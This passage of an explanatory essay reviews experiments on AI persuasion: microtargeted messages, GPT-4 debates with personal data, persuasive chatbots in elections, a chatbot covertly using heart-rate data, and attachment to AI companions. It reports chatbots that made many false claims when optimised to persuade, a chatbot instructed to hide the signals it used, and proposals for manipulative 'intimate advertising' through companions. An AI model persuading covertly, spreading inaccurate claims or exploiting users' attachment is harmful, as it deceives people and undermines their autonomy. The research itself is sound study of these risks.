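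Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may work for most people. GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what groups such as older religious Democrats believe. Or it may have known a group's typical view and written to a stereotype, which could put off the many members who don't fit it. Earlier research supports the first explanation. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, writes that this research has consistently found that political ads have small and uniform effects.

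Margetts said in a University of Oxford release (2024) that the findings went some way towards challenging "grand claims" by the leaders of big technology firms. But the two researchers agree with their critics that one trial can't settle the matter. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say they expect other experiments to find advantages to personalisation with AI. A newer model than GPT-4 might tailor messages more skilfully, but it would probably write better untargeted messages too, and the advantage of targeting depends on the difference between the two.

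*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar result from two other experiments. AI-written messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

### What a matched message has to beat

The studies that favour matching and those that don't seem to contradict each other, but they often compare the matched message with different things. Suppose a city wants its residents to support a new tram line. Half the residents are low in openness and half are high. The city's staff write four messages and measure how many points each adds to support on a scale from 0 to 100:

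| Message | Low openness | High openness | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring back the trams your grandparents rode" | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| "See your city in a whole new way" | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| An ordinary leaflet with a map and costs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Get home 20 minutes sooner" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If everyone receives the right one of the first two messages, support rises by an average of 5.5 points. If everyone receives the wrong one, it rises by 0.5. Researchers can therefore correctly report different gains from targeting, depending on what they compare matched messages with: 5 points against mismatched messages, 2.5 against the leaflet, and only 0.5 against the message about getting home sooner. Most trials would be too small to detect a 0.5-point gain.

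The city also has to work out who is high in openness. If it infers this from digital footprints with a correlation of 0.4, it will put about 63% of people in the correct half. Its targeted campaign would then gain 0.63 × 5.5 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 3.7 points. That is better than the leaflet but worse than telling everyone they will get home sooner. This calculation overstates the loss a little, because the people an algorithm misplaces tend to be near the middle of the scale, where the wrong message probably does less harm.

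The meta-analysis shows the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.30 when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives and 0.17 when it was generic. The iPhone experiments compared ads written for opposite ends of a trait, and Simchon and his co-authors compared better with worse matches, so neither design included a strong message written for everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts made both kinds of comparison in one trial. On NATO, correctly tailored messages beat falsely tailored ones by 4.7 points but lost to untargeted ones by 2.8. Without the untargeted messages, the NATO result could have looked like a success for microtargeting.

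Mismatched messages can also do harm, as the experiment with political values in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* showed. Participants read an ad for an invented organisation that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The organisation's goals were openly liberal, openly conservative or neutral. The researchers estimated that the conservative ad would leave moderate liberals' attitudes 1.05 standard deviations below those of similar people who had read the neutral ad, while the liberal ad would raise them by only 0.07. So about 94% of the estimated gap between the matched and mismatched ads came from the harm done by the mismatch.

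Matched ads clearly beat the neutral ad only among people near the political extremes. If the researchers had left out the neutral ad, their results would have looked like strong evidence for matching. This case is extreme because the ads stated their politics outright. An introvert is unlikely to take offence at a picture of a party in the same way.

The choice of comparison probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored messages to demographics and politics, and the meta-analysis suggests that matching people's motives works better than matching their age or gender. Hackenburg and Margetts also measured opinions on the issue, while the personality studies described above asked people to judge the ads. A personality-matched message might do better against the same untargeted message than GPT-4's demographically tailored ones did.

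### Newer tests of ads and donation appeals

Meguellati and his co-authors tested with 400 people whether a language model could write ads matched to openness or neuroticism as well as human experts could. Participants with the matching trait chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time and the experts' 48.9%, in effect a tie. This shows that the model could replace the experts, but not whether tailoring helped, because both sets of ads were tailored.

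In a second study, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues stopped tailoring ads to personality and used techniques meant to work on anyone, such as appeals to authority or to what other people are doing. This time participants clearly preferred the AI ads to those made by people, by 59.1% to 40.9%. The two studies used different ads, and the second added images, so the better result can't be attributed to the lack of tailoring.

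In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behaviour, though with very small sums of money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. People wrote half of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone who differed on all four.

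In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, a personalised post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, a generic one 11.1% and a falsely personalised one 11.0%. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant, but on a ten-cent bonus it came to about a quarter of a cent. Participants saw all six posts on one page, so part of the gain may have been money they would otherwise have given to another of the charities.

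The reason the two experiments differed is unclear. Both used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human-written ones. Students with training in behavioural science wrote the first set. Ordinary Americans wrote the second and aimed their personalised posts at people like themselves, so they may have known better what would persuade their readers. But the gain from personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the change between experiments could also be due to chance.

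The second experiment also suggests caution about relying on ratings. Participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 and its personalised ones 4.93 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, even though personalised posts as a whole brought in more money. False personalisation lowered the ratings of the AI's posts to 4.55. Caffier and colleagues point out that this suggests a poor match can backfire, which is a risk for any campaign working from inferred profiles.

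### What ads achieve in real campaigns

*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a testing company. The experiments tested 617 ads from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers, some of whom had ties to Swayable, had its complete archive for the period, so failed ads were not left out.

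Some ads were more persuasive than others, but it was hard to predict which. The features that helped in one election did not reliably help in the next, and common theories of advertising were of limited use. Hewitt and colleagues argue that choosing an above-average ad over a below-average one could still decide a close race. If so, a campaign may gain more by testing many ads and showing everyone the winner than by relying on a theory about what introverts like. Testing ads and showing the winner to millions of people both cost money, so the benefit goes mainly to well-funded campaigns.

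A trial of 2 million voters in five closely contested states measured how an entire digital campaign affected turnout in the 2020 presidential election. Researchers randomly selected some of the voters to receive eight months of social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, as part of a programme that cost $8.9 million. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but they appear to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so the trial could not measure whether anyone switched candidates.

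These effects are far smaller than the 5 or 6 points by which GPT-4's messages moved opinions. It is easier to shift someone's survey answer a few minutes after they have read an argument than to get them to vote, and real voters also see the other side's ads. Even if better targeting had made the ads 70% more effective, as in the first experiment by Tappin and his co-authors, the gain among Biden's likely supporters would have risen only from 4 extra voters per 1,000 to about 7. That could matter in a very close state, but it is far from controlling how people vote.

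### Does a warning help?

People might discount an ad if they knew it was tailored to their personality. Matz and her co-authors tested this in their second iPhone study by telling some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had also aimed them at particular personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed the matching effects.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings more thoroughly. They recruited British participants from the top and bottom 30% on openness and showed each of them 15 real political ads, ten of which matched their personality. A popup covered five of the matched ads until the participant closed it. In the later versions, it told readers that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants rated each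 ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5:

| Study | Participants | Non-targeted | Targeted, with warning | Targeted, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Targeted ads did better in all three studies and kept most of their advantage despite the warning. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in the third study, and only narrowly. The non-targeted ads were a poor fit for these readers, so the advantage is again mainly that of matched messages over mismatched ones.

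The researchers conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect, which is a little stronger than their results allow. They treated any change smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible, but the whole targeting advantage was only 0.15 to 0.21 points. A warning could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still have counted as negligible. In the third study, the warning removed about two fifths of it. The safer conclusion is the one in the paper's title, that warnings fail to *eliminate* the advantage.

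Carrella and colleagues suggest several reasons why the popup did so little. Participants knew that the information about their personality came from surveys they had agreed to take, and people object more to targeting when a company has inferred their traits without asking. Some readers may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since they learned from it that the ad suited them. A warning might also discourage people from clicking on an ad or sharing it even if they still think it is just as persuasive, but these studies did not measure what people did next.

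## Experiments with chatbots that know who they are talking to

A chatbot can answer objections, unlike the messages in those experiments, so it is harder to judge how much personal data adds to its persuasiveness. Suppose the tea firm replaces its advertisement with a chatbot that has each customer's profile, and sales rise. The profile may have helped, or people may just buy more tea after a conversation. To find out, the firm would have to test the same chatbot without the profile and compare it with a written message. Researchers have made both comparisons, and in the largest trial, conversation added far more to persuasion than personal information did.

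### Debating with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes the best-known experiment on personal information. Its 900 American participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and gave them a topic to debate, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. It assigned sides at random, so some people had to defend a view they didn't hold.

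The debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew their side, and again after the debate. In half of the 600 debates, one debater received the other's survey answers. When that debater was GPT-4, its instructions were to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. GPT-4 had no personality scores or digital footprint to work from, and could write only one or two sentences at each stage.

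The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. They used debates between two people, with no personal information, as the baseline:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
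| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. The 81.2% is an increase in odds, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 81.2% of people's minds or made a change of mind 81.2% more likely. If 30% of people agreed with their opponent after debating a human, for example, the odds would be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of 44%. The paper also reports that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, which is 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812).

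In the debates, participants in every group except the one facing personalised GPT-4 tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. People's opinions often harden when they have to express them, so some of GPT-4's persuasive effect may have come from preventing this.

Participants facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three quarters of the time, but this didn't seem to protect them from being persuaded. People who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more than those who thought it was human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were so good.

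The human opponents were ordinary paid participants, and the researchers suggested also testing professional campaigners and competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than experts too. But a chatbot can be more persuasive than humans for reasons unrelated to personal data.

### What the 81.2% compares

The 81.2% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the survey answers. Isolating the second effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the answers.

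The article originally described that difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04, because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. They now say this comparison can't conclusively establish any advantage from personalisation. The 48.7% estimate follows from the table, since 1.812 ÷ 1.219 is about 1.49.

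A 48.7% increase would still be substantial. By the same arithmetic as before, personalised GPT-4 would beat the unpersonalised version about 60% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. But with only 150 debates in each group, the data are consistent with both no benefit and a doubling of the odds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that personal information helps, and its uncertain result is not evidence against a benefit.

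Later papers sometimes confuse the two comparisons. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) first describes the human baseline correctly. But its sample-size calculation uses "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization", which mistakes odds for probability and attributes the whole gain to personalisation. The paper converts this figure into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations, whereas the corrected 48.7% would give about 0.22. Detecting the smaller effect takes more than twice as many participants.

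Some articles instead cite 81.7%, a figure from a working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The paper reported on the first 820 participants and used the same human baseline.

It is unclear how the survey answers helped GPT-4, if they did. Its writing style was much the same with and without them, and the researchers suspect that it chose different issues to raise. People who received the same answers did no better than other human debaters, but they had only a few minutes to read them and decide how to use them. A thesis from the University of British Columbia, *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue* (2025), found that people saw GPT-4 as more persuasive and more empathetic than human persuaders, while humans were better at learning new things about the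 person they were talking to. So at least in that setting, GPT-4's advantage didn't come from learning more about its listener.

### Conversation against a fixed message

The debate experiment had no group that simply read a message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study published in *Science*, included one. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes.

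Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by one of the same models. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more, a 52% larger effect. With GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

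*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no such advantage. One experiment, on immigration, involved 1,862 Americans, and another, on schools, involved 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The six-turn argument worked about as well as either written message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

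These experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so they should have detected a gain like the one in Britain. The most likely explanation for the different results is the amount of information people received. The American researchers wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, and their checks showed that the core arguments were largely the same in the messages and the conversations. The British conversations had no such restriction, so a model could keep adding facts as long as the participant kept replying. The motivational interviews fit this explanation, because GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments in them.

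If this is right, conversation persuades partly by getting people to take in more material than they would read in a leaflet. It may also help that the chatbot can choose material that answers the person's last objection. Neither project separates these two advantages. A study could separate them by showing some participants the arguments a chatbot had made to someone else, which would give them the same amount of information without adapting it to their replies.

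### Facts mattered more than profiles

The British experiments also tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. The table shows how many percentage points each change added, and how large the effect was without it:

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of its written message | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
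| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The reward model was a second AI that the researchers trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's own training can matter even more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, although both were thought to be the same size.

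Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two used this information, along with nine facts such as age, gender and party, to train either the chatbot or the reward model. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is very unlikely to be due to chance but made the chatbots only about 5% more persuasive.

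The 0.43 points are what the profile added to whatever the chatbot could learn from the conversation, so the full effect of adapting to a person may be larger. A chatbot without a profile still reads everything the participant types. If someone says she opposes a housing plan because her road already floods, it can discuss drainage. This may help explain why the estimate from the GPT-4 debates was so much larger. In those debates, unpersonalised GPT-4 saw very little of its opponent's writing and could write only a few sentences itself, so knowing in advance which argument to choose may have helped more. The larger estimate could also be due to chance, as that study was much smaller.

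Psychological techniques did not do especially well either. One of the eight strategies in the British experiments was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. This resembles a matched message, but it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Strategies that led the model to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points.

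Many of those claims were false. Across all the conversations, an automated check rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. In the open-source models, the reward model reduced accuracy by about two points.

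Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them false. The average chatbot in the experiments made between five and six claims, about one of them false.

The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false statements but was not significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A company that trained a chatbot only to persuade could therefore make it inaccurate without intending to deceive anyone.

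### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

People often hold opinions on policies loosely, so these may be easier to change than a choice between two well-known politicians. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change that choice before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

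Among 2,306 Americans, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The share who said they would vote for Trump was 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland, the differences were between 6 and 10 points. All these figures compare two chatbots promoting opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of one chatbot alone. Support for Harris in the pro-Harris group rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it.

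The American chatbots mostly changed the preferences of people who favoured the other candidate. They also led supporters of the promoted candidate to say they were a little more likely to vote. These results are based on stated intentions, whereas the trial of 2 million American voters described earlier used official turnout records and found much smaller effects from months of advertising.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows how far each chatbot moved preferences toward its candidate on a scale from 0 to 100:

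| Chatbot's candidate | Usual chatbot | Chatbot told to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot actually moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

In the Polish experiment, removing personalisation from the chatbots made no clear difference to how people said they would vote in the first round. The estimated change was −1.8 points for the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot and +0.4 for the pro-Nawrocki one. But the margins of error were about six points either way, so the experiment could have missed a benefit much larger than the one found in Britain.

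The results conflicted on whether personalisation made people more likely to say they would vote. Trzaskowski's personalised chatbot raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and this gain disappeared without personalisation. Nawrocki's chatbot seemed to do slightly better among his supporters when it was not personalised, though that difference could be due to chance. A real benefit from personalisation should probably have appeared for both candidates.

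### A chatbot with access to heart rate

These profiles all described fairly stable facts, but people's moods and reactions change during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. It was instructed to infer the person's state from these signals, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals.

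Participants learned about this only after their second conversation. In the first two, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of the 46 without it. These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. With sensing, participants moved an average of 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

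After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no clear evidence that its effect on their opinions also shrank. Disclosure may therefore change how people judge a chatbot more than how much it influences them. But the two later conversations always came after disclosure, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

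The experiment doesn't prove that the chatbot read emotions correctly. When the researchers switched off the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, which might have made the chatbot more persuasive on their own. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw any adaptation to emotion when the model had only the instructions or only the data. That suggests the combination mattered for the chatbot's tone, but the test didn't measure persuasion. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on, so it may have been more persuasive simply because it sounded more confident. The study had 24 participants, recruited through a university, so an effect this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

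Even so, the experiment comes closer than the others to targeting people by mood. Facebook's critics accused it of estimating teenagers' feelings from their posts and photographs, whereas a headset or watch can supply new data every few seconds. If the result holds up, data on how someone is reacting now might make a chatbot more persuasive than data on their age and party would.

### Short conversations with paid strangers

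These trials tested demographic and political profiles much more than psychological ones. None of the six survey questions in the GPT-4 debates was about personality. Salvi and colleagues expected stronger effects from personality traits or moral values, which is plausible, but their data cannot show this. The profiles were also unusually accurate because participants had described themselves. A company that inferred the same facts from chats would get some of them wrong, and messages tailored to false details can do worse than generic ones.

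The chatbots also had no long history with the people they tried to persuade. Most participants had one conversation of a few minutes, and even those in the headset study had only four short ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* suggests that repeated contact might increase the effect, or that hard-to-obtain facts about a person might be more useful than the usual survey answers. A chatbot with months of memory would be more likely to have such facts, but months of conversation could also give people time to notice and resist its persuasive habits.

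According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put them on guard, or led some to report a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one. Outside an experiment, a chatbot could recommend a product during a conversation about something else, and the user might not recognise this as persuasion.

The topics also often had little to do with people's lives. Someone with no strong feelings about school uniforms can change her answer without consequence. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which some participants bring a real decision, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. A language model turns the decision into a statement, and participants rate their agreement with it before and after the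 conversation. Other participants discuss an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats, which shows how much the ratings change without any relevant argument.

Paying participants may matter most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long conversations full of information are the most persuasive, but that people may not choose to have them. Suppose a written message raises support among its readers by 6 points, and a conversation with a chatbot raises it by 9 among those who have one. If 400 of every 1,000 people read the message and only 50 have the conversation, the message raises average support across all 1,000 by 2.4 points and the conversation by 0.45. A campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The operator of an AI companion doesn't have this problem, because its users already come back to talk for their own reasons.

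## Whether a relationship with an AI companion makes people easier to influence

James Muldoon, who has spoken with hundreds of people who use AI companions, expects companies to start selling things through these relationships. In Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation*, he imagines a companion that has information about its user's hobbies and recent stress, and sends her a link to hiking boots when she is most likely to buy. He calls this "intimate advertising" and thinks companies could steer people toward political candidates in the same way. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) similarly describes an "intimacy economy" in which companies profit from deepening their users' emotional involvement.

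The argument combines four claims:

1. People tell a companion more than they would reveal to a platform such as Facebook.
2. These disclosures, together with the companion's memory, give its operator a better profile.
3. Attachment makes users trust the companion more and suspect it less.
4. The operator can therefore steer them more easily, even against their own interests.

Someone could accept the first three and still reject the last, since people ignore the advice of friends they trust all the time.

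In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that personalising a chatbot strongly affects its users. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells personalised chatbots, but they registered their main tests in advance. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) leaves open whether repeated contact with a shopping chatbot would build trust or make people more sceptical.

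### What people tell their companions

The best evidence on disclosure comes from real conversations on Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the service, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories, a total of 4,664 sessions. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions, and 68.0% included romantic or intimate role-play. The paper's supplement lists the subjects on which people revealed the most, including suicidal thoughts, addiction, bereavement and stress at work, most of which an advertiser could only guess at from Likes.

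The donors were not typical users, though, as they had scored higher on willingness to disclose than the people who kept their chats private. Role-play also makes the chats harder to interpret. In one session, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies, and a company that took this literally would build an inaccurate profile of the user.

Zhang and colleagues' study supports only part of the first claim. It shows that people tell companions very private things, but not that they reveal more to companions than elsewhere, because it didn't compare these chats with what the same people revealed on social media. Zaman and Garimella came closer by comparing chat logs with search histories, but their study didn't involve companions.

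### What memory adds

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether it matters how much information a chatbot has about its user. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all their earlier sessions. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and character, and a third group's chatbot had no information about them. Participants in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation.

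Personalisation made little difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, and closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people without one. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the cause may have been its instructions to sound personal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can come across as intrusive if it seems to know someone too early. Over the next four days, the gap shrank by about half for the group with questionnaire profiles, but the group whose chatbot had memory showed no clear sign of catching up.

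After the last session, the researchers tested whether people had become too trusting. Participants had to suggest alternative uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The chatbot offered ideas, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted more of the plausible ideas, by about half an idea on average. They also seemed to reveal slightly more about themselves, averaging 3.34 personal details per session compared with 3.04, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

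Akbulut and colleagues had not planned either of these last two comparisons as a main test, so the results could be due to chance. If the results are real, memory makes people slightly more receptive and open without making them gullible. Disclosing more would also give the chatbot more to remember, so the effect could grow over months, which a five-day trial can't detect.

The second claim is therefore plausible but may matter less than Muldoon supposes. Months of chats should produce a good profile, but personal information added less than half a percentage point in the large British persuasion experiments, and here it hardly affected closeness or judgement.

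### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Warmth mattered more than memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and show an interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They produced five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), by varying the amount added or subtracted.

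The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomised whether people talked about emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table shows how many points the warm versions and the emotional topics added, on scales from 0 to 100:

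| Measure | Warm instead of cold chatbot | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal facts | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |

People with warm chatbots were also 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. Even when chatbots remembered nothing, people found the warm ones more personalised, so users may not always be able to tell whether a chatbot knows them or is just friendly.

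Reliance is the closest of these measures to influence, because it includes acting on the chatbot's advice. Warmth raised reliance by less than three points, and talking about personal matters raised it three times as much as warmth did. The effect of topic is partly to be expected, because someone discussing a troubled marriage gets advice they can act on, which someone debating transport policy usually doesn't. Even so, an operator who wanted more influence might gain more by getting users to discuss their problems than by making the chatbot warmer.

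Attachment peaked at a warmth of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same scale without any steering, and that models were becoming warmer each year.

The trial also measured liking a chatbot separately from wanting it. In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4. People also grew sadder at parting from their chatbots. By the end, 23% of participants wanted their chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a warm chatbot, instead of politics with a cold one, one more person will show this pattern.

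These results support the attachment part of the third claim, because random assignment rules out the explanation that needy people chose warm chatbots. They are weaker evidence about suspicion, because Kirk and colleagues did not report whether attached users were slower to notice bad advice or a hidden motive, and nobody in the trial tried to sell them anything.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A slightly earlier trial by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows why separating cause from correlation is important. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

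The random assignments had small effects. With time spent held constant, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Users of either voice were about 0.1 points less dependent than people who typed. These figures are harder to interpret because the assignment also changed how long people talked. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Holding time constant therefore leaves out any dependence a voice causes by keeping people talking longer.

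The more alarming findings are correlations. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. Heavy use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more. Those who trusted ChatGPT more were also more dependent on it, which fits the intimacy argument, but the researchers measured both at the end, so dependence could have produced the trust. The researchers describe such results as a source of hypotheses, not as tests of them.

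Personal conversations raised reliance in the British trial but slightly lowered dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial. These results seem to conflict, but the comparisons differed. Kirk's comparison group had to discuss government policy, while Fang's could talk about anything, including their own problems. The trials also measured different outcomes, since someone can follow a chatbot's advice without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Neither trial included people who used no chatbot, although Kirk's team compared its participants with a separate group who had only one conversation.

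### Who becomes attached

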